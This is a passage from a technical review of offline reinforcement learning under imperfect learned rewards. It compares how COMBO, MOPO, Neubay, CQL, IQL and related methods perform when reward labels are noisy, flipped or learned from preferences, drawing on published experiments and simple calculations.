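COMBO has no uncertainty estimate. It trains its Q-function on a mixture of recorded transitions (a share $f$) and generated ones, and adds a term to the loss that lowers Q-values on generated pairs and raises them on recorded pairs. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often a pair occurs in the dataset, as before, and $\rho(s,a)$ how often it occurs in the rollouts. In a finite problem, the extra term amounts to subtracting this from every training target:

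$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - \mu(s,a)}{f\mu(s,a) + (1-f)\rho(s,a)}$$

With $f = 0.5$, a pair that occurs only in rollouts loses $2\beta$, a pair three times as common in rollouts as in the data loses $\beta$, and a pair equally common in both loses nothing. A pair that occurs only in the data gains $2\beta$.

The penalty depends only on these frequencies, so it counters overestimates caused by wrong rewards as well as those caused by wrong next states. On a pair that occurs only in rollouts, it fully offsets a reward that is too high by up to $2\beta$. In this respect COMBO handles reward error better than MOPO, because it doesn't need to detect the error first. But it also penalises generated transitions whose rewards are accurate, and it doesn't reduce the overestimate on a pair that is equally common in the data and the rollouts.

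COMBO's theory accounts for reward error at least partly. Its bound on Q-values contains $|r - \hat r|$ and the dynamics error, both weighted by $1-f$, and a large enough $\beta$ outweighs them. The remaining weight $f$ applies to recorded transitions, where the proof assumes that the average recorded reward of a state-action pair differs from the true one only by sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Labels from a preference-trained reward model don't meet this assumption if the model is systematically wrong, because more data doesn't reduce such an error.

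A second result guarantees that COMBO's policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy. Its final statement includes the sampling error, the dynamics error and the benefit of the penalty, but no error from the learned reward. An intermediate step includes the learned model's reward error, which the proof then removes using the same assumption about recorded rewards. As stated, that assumption doesn't cover a network's predictions for transitions outside the data, so the guarantee is less secure than it looks when the reward is learned.

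In experiments, COMBO did well on tasks where the policy had to leave the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings made for one task, replaced the rewards with the correct ones for another, and trained each method on the result:

| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jumping (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Angled running (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
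| Closing a door (success) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

COMBO outperformed CQL on all three tasks, even though CQL trained only on correct rewards and COMBO relied partly on predicted ones. So a reward model trained on correct labels can be accurate enough outside the data that the policy gains more from the extra freedom than it loses to reward errors. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

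### Reward scale

A penalty of fixed size makes the scale of the learned reward matter. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and the penalties $\lambda u$ are 0.3 and 0:

| Reward model | First action | Second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.6 | first |
| halves all rewards | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.3 | second |
| halves all rewards, $\lambda$ halved too | 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.3 | first |

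Without a penalty, the first action scores higher under either reward model. With the penalty, the choice changes once the learned rewards fall below 75% of the true ones. Rewards that are too large make the penalty count for too little. An action with a reward of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.3 scores 0.5, below a safe action with a reward of 0.6 and no penalty. If the reward model doubles every reward, the penalized action scores 1.3 and the safe one 1.2.

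Small rewards can do further harm in tasks where episodes can end early. If Hopper's learned reward is 0.2 per step and the uncertainty penalty is 0.3, each step has a net reward of -0.1, so the agent gets a higher return by falling over and ending the episode sooner.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) varied $\lambda$ in their method, Neubay, which normally has no penalty. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so $\lambda$ values are roughly comparable between tasks. NeoRL is another benchmark with the same three robots but narrower data.

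| Datasets | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and hopping (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Making all rewards five times smaller is roughly equivalent to making $\lambda$ five times larger, so the first row can be used to estimate how much a scale error might lower the average score. At $\lambda = 0.2$, rewards five times too small would lower it by about 7 points, and rewards 25 times too small by about 23. These estimates are approximate because other parts of the algorithm may also respond to scale. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. A suitable penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, and Ni and colleagues note that the datasets that benefited each needed a different $\lambda$.

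In MOPO's theory, $\lambda$ is proportional to $r_{\max}$, so it adjusts automatically to the scale of the rewards. In practice, someone has to retune it or rescale the learned rewards. To tune COMBO without a simulator, Yu and colleagues choose the settings with the smallest gap between Q-values on generated and recorded state-action pairs. But a larger $\beta$ lowers this gap directly, and this rule can't detect wrong rewards in the data.

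Scale is not a special weakness of model-based methods, since CQL's $\alpha$ and IQL's $\beta$ depend on it in a similar way.

### Pessimism about the reward itself

A more direct remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree, or to use the lowest of their predictions. If five models made independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest prediction would be too high in only one case in 32. But reward models trained on the same labels don't make independent errors. They tend to disagree where labels are missing but agree where labels are misleading. Subtracting a multiple of their disagreement gives a lower bound on the true reward only where the error is smaller than the amount subtracted, and checking this takes more labels.

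Ni and colleagues give a small example with no dynamics. An agent chooses between two arms 100 times. The dataset contains only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The predictions of an ensemble of reward models trained on this dataset differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the first arm. This protects it if the second arm is worse, but it never finds out if the second arm is better.

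The pessimistic method of Zhan and colleagues has a stronger guarantee. With $\mathcal R$ for its set of reward functions that fit the preferences well, it looks for the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{r' \in \mathcal R} J_{r'}(\pi)$$

If the true reward is in the set, a policy's minimum return over the set is a lower bound on its true return. This is less pessimistic than taking the lowest reward for each transition. Suppose one function in the set gives 1 to states on the left and 0 to states on the right, and another does the reverse. A policy that divides its time equally between the two sides has an average reward of 0.5 under both functions. Taking the lower reward in every state would give it an average of 0. The guarantee fails if the true reward isn't in the set, for instance because the people's choices don't follow the assumed probability model or because the network can't represent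 the reward.

A model-based method also needs protection against dynamics errors. Ni and colleagues give a general form of conservative offline learning that allows for both kinds of error by taking the worst case over models that each combine a reward function with dynamics. This worst case covers reward error only if the models differ in their rewards. When an ensemble has learned from one set of wrong reward labels, its members differ in their dynamics but predict nearly the same rewards on the labelled transitions.

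### Long rollouts without a penalty

Neubay replaces the worst case with an average. It trains 100 networks, each of which predicts the reward and the next state, and uses a single network for each whole rollout. The policy has a memory of past states, actions and rewards, so it can learn during an episode which network best matches the environment. In the example with two arms, such an agent briefly tries the unknown arm and then chooses the better one. This adaptation relies on seeing rewards after deployment. If the reward came from preferences, the deployed policy would see no true rewards, only the reward model's predictions, which would have the same errors as before.

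Without a penalty, Neubay needs another way to limit overestimated values, and it uses long rollouts. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimated value of the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j + \gamma^H Q(s_H,a_H)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final Q-value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Long rollouts therefore reduce the influence of the unreliable values that Sims and colleagues found at the ends of short rollouts. But the estimate then depends on rewards predicted for states many steps into the rollout. Ni and colleagues argue that these predictions are less biased than the Q-values, provided the model generalises.

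To keep the model usable for that long, Ni and colleagues normalise the networks' hidden features and stop a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Stopping doesn't count as a terminal state, so it carries no penalty. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Neubay averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and hopping datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. With a stricter threshold, which 10% of recorded pairs exceed, the average fell to 22.5 because the policies relied too much on overestimated Q-values.

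These results go against the idea that a method must become fragile as it relies more on predicted rewards, though the reward model was trained on true logged rewards. Ni and colleagues also measured the difference between predicted and true rewards along 200 rollouts, and found that normalising the features kept the predictions stable. They didn't test how the final score changes with reward error, so the results don't show how much error Neubay can tolerate.

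### Cutting rollouts that leave the data

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are more cautious. They argue that a rollout can drift into unrealistic behaviour even if each step looks plausible, so they judge the last eight transitions together. A network trained on recorded trajectories converts each eight-transition window into a list of 64 numbers, which the method uses to measure the window's average distance to the ten nearest recorded windows. If that distance is above the 95th percentile for recorded windows, the method discards the new transition and ends the rollout, again without treating the end as a terminal state. Accepted rollouts averaged 3.7 to 6.2 steps, depending on the robot.

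On HalfCheetah, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the error in the predicted states, compared with 0.31 for disagreement between the dynamics models. Kim and Sreenath then trained policies on 100 episodes instead of the full 1,000. The table gives mean scores over five runs:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Ten-step rollouts | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
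| Stopping when models disagree | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| Stopping when the window leaves the data | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

The gain over stopping by disagreement is 1.7 to 4.1 points, and each score has a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points, so this gain is much less certain than the gain over using no rollouts.

The dynamics models predict only the next state, and Kim and Sreenath compute the reward by applying the reward function to the predicted state and the action. They describe no reward model and measure only state error. With a learned reward, the same cutoff would keep the reward model's inputs close to recorded behaviour, which should reduce extrapolation errors. But the windows contain only states and actions, so a recorded behaviour with a wrong reward would always pass the test. When people have compared only a small share of the segments, a rollout can also stay close to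 the data but far from anything they judged.

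## Imperfect learned rewards in model-free training

A learned reward usually captures the task roughly but misjudges some transitions. Researchers have measured how much such mistakes hurt the performance of several model-free methods, either by training reward models of different quality or by deliberately corrupting the reward labels.

### Success classifiers for a robot arm

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues made an early measurement in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), using a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an object into a box and stacking a banana, with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. The true reward is 1 after success and 0 before it, so their reward models are classifiers that mark each time step as success or failure. They trained the policy with critic-regularised regression (CRR), which copies recorded actions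 with weights from a learned value function, much like the last step of IQL.

Accuracy is a poor measure for such a classifier, because few steps are successes. Episodes ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, so in a successful episode of 200 steps, a classifier that never predicts success is right about 90% of the time. Konyushkova and colleagues instead used precision (the share of predicted successes that were real), the F-score (which also reflects how many real successes the classifier found) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

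All three measures correlated with the return of the trained policy, but not strongly. Classifiers with very high scores reliably trained good policies. Among classifiers with lower scores, the scores were of little use for predicting which would train the best policy, and on the insertion task some low-scoring classifiers still trained useful policies. Cloning the demonstrations reached only one to two thirds of the score that CRR got with the true reward, so there was room for learned rewards to improve on cloning.

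Low precision can be harmless partly because precision does not depend on where the false alarms occur. Suppose a classifier finds all 20 success steps of an episode but also marks the 20 steps before them, when the gripper is already closing in on the goal. Its precision is 50%, but its reward still leads the arm to the goal. If the 20 false alarms were in a corner of the workspace instead, the precision would be the same, but the reward could lead the arm into the corner.

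### Giving unlabelled episodes a reward of zero

Researchers trained several of these classifiers with some labels they knew were wrong. Konyushkova and colleagues had a few labelled demonstrations and thousands of unlabelled episodes. They marked every step of the unlabelled episodes as failure, although some of those episodes succeeded.

In a task with a rare reward, most of these zeros are correct. The wrong ones may do no more than rescale the reward. Suppose 10% of the steps in the demonstrations are successes with the correct label, and 2% of the steps in the unlabelled episodes are successes with the label 0. If both sets count equally in the cross-entropy loss and their success states look alike, the best prediction for a success state is

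$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.02} = 0.83$$

and the best prediction for any other state is 0. The learned reward is then 0.83 times the true one, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

One can also skip the reward model and train directly on these labels, which are 1 for every step of a demonstration and 0 for everything else. The Q-function then averages the labels itself, because it fits the mean target over similar transitions. The transitions labelled 0 still contain correct next states, so value can spread backwards through them. In the experiments, this worked well on the box task but did worse than behavioural cloning on insertion and sliding.

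A likely cause of such failures is that some actions have reward labels in a larger share of their recordings than others. Suppose a good action has a true reward of 1 and is labelled in 10% of its recordings, while a mediocre action has a true reward of 0.5 and is labelled in 50%. If unlabelled recordings are given a reward of zero, the average rewards are 0.10 and 0.25, so the mediocre action looks better. The problem is worse in tasks that give a reward at every step, such as running forward, because almost every filled-in zero is wrong.

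### Flipped preference labels

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, tested the effect of wrong labels more directly. They took existing human preferences for six D4RL datasets, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs each, and flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to assign rewards to the whole dataset, and then trained IQL, with eight runs per setting. They also measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards of individual transitions.

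The table shows results for two of the reward models, averaged over the six datasets. Preference Transformer (PT) trains on pairs of segments with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. SARA, the method that Rajaram and colleagues propose, breaks up the pairs, computes one representation of all the preferred segments, and rewards behaviour for its similarity to that representation. IQL averaged 76.2 with the true reward.

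| Labels flipped | PT: score | PT: correlation | SARA: score | SARA: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 0.17 | 77.8 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 0.08 | 78.0 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 0.01 | 77.7 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 61.2 | −0.08 | 70.7 | 0.20 |

Flipping 10% of the labels did not lower scores on average, but flipping 40% lowered PT's score by about 16 points and SARA's by about 7. Real labellers can make mistakes nearly that often. Rajaram and colleagues cite error rates of 5% to 38%, and disagreement between labellers of about 25%.

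Random flips shouldn't reverse any preference if there are enough labels. If people prefer segment $A$ with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the labels is flipped, the label favours $A$ with probability $f + (1-2f)p$, which is above one half whenever $p$ is. But flips bring this probability closer to one half. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, it falls to 0.58, and telling that apart from a coin toss takes at least 25 times as many labels as without flips. A few hundred pairs are then not enough, and the reward model fits some of the noise.

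With correct labels, PT's reward had a surprisingly low average correlation of 0.17 with the true reward, yet IQL did as well on it as on the true one. One reason may be that preferences only loosely determine the rewards of individual steps. Another is that IQL hardly needs a reward on some of these datasets. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, PT's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11 as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 20%, but the score stayed at 109, close to what cloning gets there without any reward. At 40% flipped labels, the correlation was −0.14 and the score fell to 93.7, so a misleading reward was probably worse than none.

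The results for single datasets are noisy. On Hopper's medium-replay data, PT scored 74.5, 86.3, 49.8 and 58.7 as more labels were flipped, with standard deviations between 8 and 26 points, so the rise from 74.5 to 86.3 doesn't show that 10% wrong labels help.

Preference-based training can remain sensitive to label errors even without a reward model. Rajaram and colleagues also ran DPPO, which trains the policy directly from preferences. Its score on Hopper's medium-expert data fell from 108.1 to 28.9 when they flipped 20% of the labels.

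### Better preference predictions with similar returns

If IQL tolerates some reward error, improving the reward model may not improve the policy. Zhou and Biyik (2026) observed this in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which compares five ways of choosing which pairs to have labelled. For each method, a simulated labeller labelled 68 pairs per task and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong at random. They measured reward model quality by average log-likelihood on new pairs, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

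In a side test of how the methods scale, Zhou and Biyik's own method scored −0.26 on this measure, an ensemble of five networks −0.52, and a method that samples models by dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) −0.72. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.49 for the correct label, the last being no better than guessing. Yet when Zhou and Biyik trained IQL on the learned rewards for 12 D4RL tasks, all five methods led to similar returns, about the same as those from the true reward or slightly below them.

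Log-likelihood depends on the scale of the reward as well as on the order of the segments, and this may account for part of the result. A reward model that gives probability 0.9 to the segment it ranks higher, and is right 90% of the time, has a log-likelihood of −0.33. Doubling all its rewards raises the probability to 0.99 and lowers the log-likelihood to −0.45 without changing the order of the segments. Zhou and Biyik normalised the learned rewards before running IQL, which would have removed this kind of scale error before it could affect the policy.

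The datasets may account for another part. As a check, Zhou and Biyik trained IQL on each task with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, these runs gave a lower bound on performance and runs with the true reward gave an upper bound, so the reward made some difference. But the average over 12 tasks includes any dataset where the two bounds are close, and on such a dataset no reward model could have done much better than another.

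### Corrupted rewards in CQL and IQL

In the experiments so far, a reward model stood between the wrong labels and the learner. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, left it out and damaged the recorded rewards themselves. They used D4RL's medium-replay datasets and altered 30% of the transitions. In the random version they added noise with a scale of one standard deviation, and in the adversarial version they multiplied the reward by −1. The scores are averages over four runs:

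| Method | HalfCheetah, noise | Walker2d, noise | Hopper, noise | HalfCheetah, negated | Walker2d, negated | Hopper, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| CQL | 32.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | −1.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 |
| IQL | 42.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 42.6 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| EDAC | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 |
| MSG | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |

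On Walker2d and Hopper, CQL and IQL stayed far above cloning, so they were still learning from the damaged rewards. Rajaram and colleagues got 77.5 on Walker2d and 92.3 on Hopper from IQL with the true reward. IQL with the damaged rewards scored 4 to 12 points lower on Walker2d and 23 to 35 lower on Hopper, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different code.

Negating 30% of the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged if the 30% are a random sample. The average reward of a state and action becomes $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$, so the rewards are scaled by a positive factor, with added noise. The average would change sign only if more than 50% were negated. For CQL, shrinking rewards to 0.4 of their size acts like making $\alpha$ 2.5 times as large, which should pull the policy towards the data.

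That cannot explain CQL's −1.7 on HalfCheetah, since a policy close to the data would score about 36. CQL also scored around −2 on this dataset when Yang and colleagues adversarially corrupted the actions or the next states. These low scores seem more likely to come from unstable training on this dataset than from a particular sensitivity to wrong rewards.

Not all model-free methods tolerate reward error. The model-free methods EDAC and MSG train many Q-functions and lower the value of actions on which the Q-functions disagree. Under random noise, EDAC scored below behavior cloning on Walker2d and Hopper, and both methods were very sensitive even when only 10% of the rewards were noisy. Noise in the recorded rewards may make the Q-functions disagree about actions the dataset covers well, so the methods would wrongly lower the value of those actions.

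Corrupting next states lowered scores more than corrupting rewards. With random noise in 30% of the next states, IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper and CQL scored 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return IQL loses. The part due to corruption is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions, $M$ is a density ratio that measures how well the data covers the policies involved, and $\zeta$ is the total corruption, which for rewards alone is twice the sum of the absolute errors. This is too loose to explain the experiments. Even with perfect coverage ($M = 1$), $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.1 in 30% of the rewards, it allows a loss of about 4,900 points when no return exceeds 100. The term goes to zero only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset, and a constant 30% doesn't satisfy that condition.

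### Inverted labels in glucose control

The greatest tolerance of imperfect rewards appears in a medical simulation. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) trained insulin controllers for three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Their method, PAINT, lets a patient draw a curve under past glucose readings to show which periods were good, and fits a reward model to the curve. In the experiments, simple formulas labelled 10,000 of the 100,000 recorded samples in place of patients.

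Emerson and colleagues then negated a growing share of the labels. The controllers still performed well with 80% of the labels negated, and got much worse only at 100%. Adding noise of up to ten times the labels' standard deviation also did little harm.

Averaging can explain the second result but not the first. The formulas were mostly simple functions of blood glucose, so a smooth network can in effect average over thousands of samples, and averaging over 10,000 shrinks the noise to a tenth of a standard deviation. But when a share $f$ of the labels is inverted, the average label is $(1-2f)r$. At 80% this is $-0.6r$, so a reward model that fits the labels well has learned the opposite of what the patient wants.

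The protection must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from the policy update. PAINT uses a version of TD3 with a cloning term, but the policy copies an earlier policy $\pi_0$ instead of the recorded actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-\pi_0(s))^2\big]$$

Emerson and colleagues had trained $\pi_0$ on a standard measure of glucose risk, which is a correct reward. The patient's goals, such as more time in the healthy range, were close to what $\pi_0$ was already doing, so a controller that mostly ignored the feedback would still have looked good. Emerson and colleagues offer a similar explanation and also point to the pessimism of offline learning in general. PAINT therefore shows that a designer can make a controller safe against bad feedback, but it provides little evidence about how accurate a reward model must be when the feedback is the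 only source of information about the task.

### When reward quality did matter

An imperfect reward can work with one learner and fail with another. Konyushkova and colleagues gave one of their learned rewards to D4PG, an actor-critic method that trains its policy to maximise the Q-function without copying recorded actions. With the true reward, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two of the robot-arm tasks and non-zero scores on the other two. With the learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR stayed close to its scores with the true reward. They attribute this difference to CRR using the reward only to weight recorded actions. Yang and colleagues removed parts of IQL one at a time and similarly concluded that the copying step contributed more to its robustness than expectile regression did.

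The model-based methods MOPO and COMBO also lack a copying step, because they update their policies with soft actor-critic. If they turn out to be more sensitive to the reward than IQL, the missing step may be part of the reason, along with the generated rollouts.

The reward model's training data also mattered. Konyushkova and colleagues first trained a classifier only on demonstrations with a label at every step, using between 16 and 47 episodes per task. Policies trained on its rewards sometimes did no better than behavioural cloning. When they added the unlabelled episodes to the classifier's training data with the label 0, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward. Using up to eight times as many labelled demonstrations improved the demonstration-only classifier but seldom made it as good as the one that also used unlabelled episodes, presumably because the demonstrations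 contained too few examples of failure. So even though a model-free method trains only on the recorded data, the reward model can be wrong about much of that data.

In these experiments, all the deliberately corrupted labels were chosen at random, regardless of what the robot or patient was doing. IQL's tolerance of 10% random flips therefore doesn't imply that it tolerates systematic errors, which more data doesn't average out.

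Narrow data hides reward errors and also limits what a correct reward can do. In one test, Emerson and colleagues rewarded larger insulin doses in the two hours before meals, but the trained controller gave more insulin after meals instead. The recorded doses varied only half as much before meals as after them, so the data contained few examples of the rewarded behaviour. Time in the healthy range after meals still rose from 33.2% to 44.2%.

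Some researchers have responded by building datasets on which a policy's performance depends on the learned reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a dataset meant to objectively reflect the effect of the estimated reward, along with a method that sorts segments into ranked lists. The labeller still only says which of two segments is better, or that they are equal. But a list with $A$ above $B$ above $C$ also implies that the gap between $A$ and $C$ is larger than the gap between $A$ and $B$, which can't be inferred from separate pairs. On the new dataset, reward models trained this way led to significantly better policies than the usual pairwise reward models did, even with fewer labels.

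## Measured effects of reward error in model-based training

The effect of reward error is harder to measure in a model-based method, because a change that makes the predicted rewards worse usually makes the predicted states worse too.

### Five model designs trained on the same data

In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, an early measurement of these effects, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues compared five designs for a model that learns from camera images. Four predict both future images and future rewards. They differ in whether the model steps forward from image to image or in a compressed internal state, and in whether it predicts the reward from the images or from that state. The fifth predicts only rewards.

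The seven tasks were standard simulations, such as making a two-legged cheetah run, balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup. Each had a maximum score of 1,000. For each task, Babaeizadeh and colleagues pooled the episodes that all the designs had collected during earlier online training, then trained every design on the resulting 1.25 million samples.

In all of the designs, the agent planned its actions with the cross-entropy method rather than learning a policy. It sampled a set of action sequences, used the model to predict the total reward of each, and kept the best few. It then sampled new sequences close to those and repeated the process. Because the planner keeps picking the sequences with the highest predicted reward, it can exploit overestimated rewards much as a policy can.

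Babaeizadeh and colleagues then calculated, for each task, the correlation between the designs' median reward error on held-out episodes and their scores. A negative correlation means the more accurate designs scored higher. The last column of the table gives the correlation recalculated from the published numbers without the reward-only design, whose network is at least 60 times smaller than the others.

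| Task | Lowest and highest score | Correlation, five designs | Correlation, four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 217–503 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Arm, reach a target | 981–999 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Walker, walk | 300–731 | −0.61 | −0.24 |
| Cart and pole, swing up | 258–685 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Finger, spin an object | 148–373 | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Ball, catch in a cup | 910–996 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
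| Cart and pole, balance | 411–979 | +0.86 | +0.89 |

With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the cheetah's does. But even the cheetah designs fall into two groups. Three have errors between 0.04 and 0.08 and score about 500, while the other two have errors above 0.2 and score 217 and 282. Within the better group, one design has almost twice the error of another and nearly the same score (502.2 and 502.6). A threshold below which reward error makes no difference would therefore fit the data as well as a steady decline in score as error rises.

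On the ball and reaching tasks, all the designs scored close to the maximum. Babaeizadeh and colleagues warn that this makes the positive correlation for the ball task misleading, but it also makes the negative correlation for the reaching task misleading. The designs' scores there differ by at most 18 points, with standard deviations between runs of 7 to 16 points. On the walking and swing-up tasks, much of the correlation comes from the reward-only design, which differs from the others in far more than its reward error.

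The +0.86 for balancing can't be a ceiling effect, because the scores range from 411 to 979. The two designs with the highest scores also had the largest reward errors. Both step forward from image to image, so they may have predicted the movement of the cart and pole well enough to make up for their reward errors.

The reward error also includes some dynamics error. Each model has to predict rewards for future steps, and the designs that predict images predict those rewards from predicted images or internal states. So even the correlation of −0.98 doesn't show that inaccurate reward prediction caused the weaker designs to perform worse.

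### Optimistic errors and short-sighted planners

In another test, Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained the models for the cheetah task on low-reward states only, then checked their predictions on high-reward episodes. Two of the three designs that had scored about 500 on the full data were pessimistic and rarely predicted too high a reward. A design that had scored only 282 extrapolated better to high rewards but often overestimated them, which the researchers consider the likely reason for its low score. Planning favours actions whose rewards are overestimated, so overestimates would plausibly do more harm than underestimates of the same size. But the test covers only one task and a handful of models, and the average error in the table does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

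They also ran the planner with the simulator's true dynamics and rewards. On the reaching task, which gives reward only at the target, the planner scored 85 with the simulator and averaged at least 480 with each learned model in the online experiments. On the balancing task, it scored 595 with the simulator and 849 with the best learned model. The planner looks only a short way ahead, so on the reaching task the true reward gives it no guidance unless one of its sampled sequences happens to hit the target. A learned reward that rises a little near the target would give it a direction, much like potential-based shaping. Sims and colleagues found a similar failure with a perfect model, but its cause was wrong values at the ends of short rollouts.

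In the online experiments, Babaeizadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of model size by training smaller versions of two of the designs and again comparing errors with scores. Reward error correlated positively with score in 10 of the 14 cases, meaning that agents with worse reward predictions tended to score higher. Image error correlated negatively with score in 13 of the 14. Babaeizadeh and colleagues offer exploration as one explanation. Exploration plays no part with a fixed dataset, so the positive correlations don't carry over to offline training.

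### COMBO, CQL and IQL with learned rewards

A direct comparison would train a model-based and a model-free method on the same imperfect reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *LEASE*, where they also state that model-based methods are more sensitive to errors in the reward model and generally need a more accurate one.

Their method, LEASE, tries to get by with few preference labels:

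1. Train three reward networks on 100 labelled pairs of segments, and an ensemble of dynamics models on the recorded transitions.
2. Let the current policy generate new segments in the dynamics model.
3. Use the reward networks to decide which segment of each generated pair is better.
4. Keep a pair only if the networks' average probability for the chosen segment is above a threshold (0.85 for the walking and hopping robots) and their predictions differ little.
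5. Retrain the reward networks on the human labels and the generated ones, and continue training the policy.

CQL and IQL trained their policies on the recorded transitions, so with them the generated segments served only to improve the reward model. COMBO also trains its policy on generated transitions. The table shows the average normalised scores, which for CQL and IQL come from three runs:

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | COMBO |
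|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 78.4 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 98.6 | 108.1 | 79.1 |
| Hopper medium | 56.5 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 56.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 53.2 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| Average | 64.4 | 66.0 | 62.9 |

COMBO has the lowest score on five of the six datasets, but on three of those it is less than 2 points behind the best method. On the sixth, it beats both model-free methods by more than 13 points. COMBO scores 1.5 points below CQL on average, which is weak support for a general claim about model-based methods.

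The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't isolate reward error. They give no scores for the three methods with the true reward in the same code, so we can't tell how much performance each method lost to reward error. COMBO's low score on Walker2d medium-expert might come from the reward, the dynamics model or the settings. The three methods didn't all use the same reward model, because LEASE retrains its reward model on segments from the policy it is training. Liu and colleagues also didn't vary the reward quality for COMBO, so their statement about sensitivity is an untested interpretation of the table.

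The model-free methods were tested with different numbers of labels, and the results suggest that these methods can also depend heavily on the reward. IQL scored 94.3 on Hopper medium-expert and 91.0 on HalfCheetah medium-expert with 2,000 human labels, but 56.0 and 59.1 with 100 labels and no generated ones. On Walker2d medium-expert, it lost only 4 points.

Part of this drop may come from differences in networks and settings, because the scores for 2,000 labels are from another group's experiments. Liu and colleagues checked this for CQL by running the other group's method with 100 labels. The average fell from 64.5 to 62.8, while CQL with 100 labels averaged 59.4 in their own code. Having fewer labels therefore explains only about a third of CQL's apparent loss. They report no such check for IQL.

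On some datasets, the number of labels made almost no difference. With the other group's code, 100, 500 and 1,000 labels gave scores of 56.6, 55.8 and 55.6 on Hopper medium, and between 43.3 and 43.4 on HalfCheetah medium. Liu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the reward has little effect there. COMBO, CQL and IQL also score nearly the same on these two datasets, so the scores can't show whether a method tolerates reward errors.

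### A reward model that trains on its own labels

LEASE also shows how generated rollouts can make a reward model worse. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, it labels segments containing that behaviour as preferred. It then trains on these labels as if they were correct, so the overestimate can grow. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards the overrated behaviour and generates more of it.

The thresholds in step 4 are meant to prevent this. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the reward model's predictions shrank to a narrow range and became less accurate than when it was trained with no generated labels. IQL scored 54.5 on HalfCheetah medium-expert without the thresholds and 60.2 with them. But the thresholds only remove pairs on which the reward networks have low confidence or disagree. If all three networks have learned the same mistake from the same 100 labels, the thresholds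 don't remove the resulting wrong labels.

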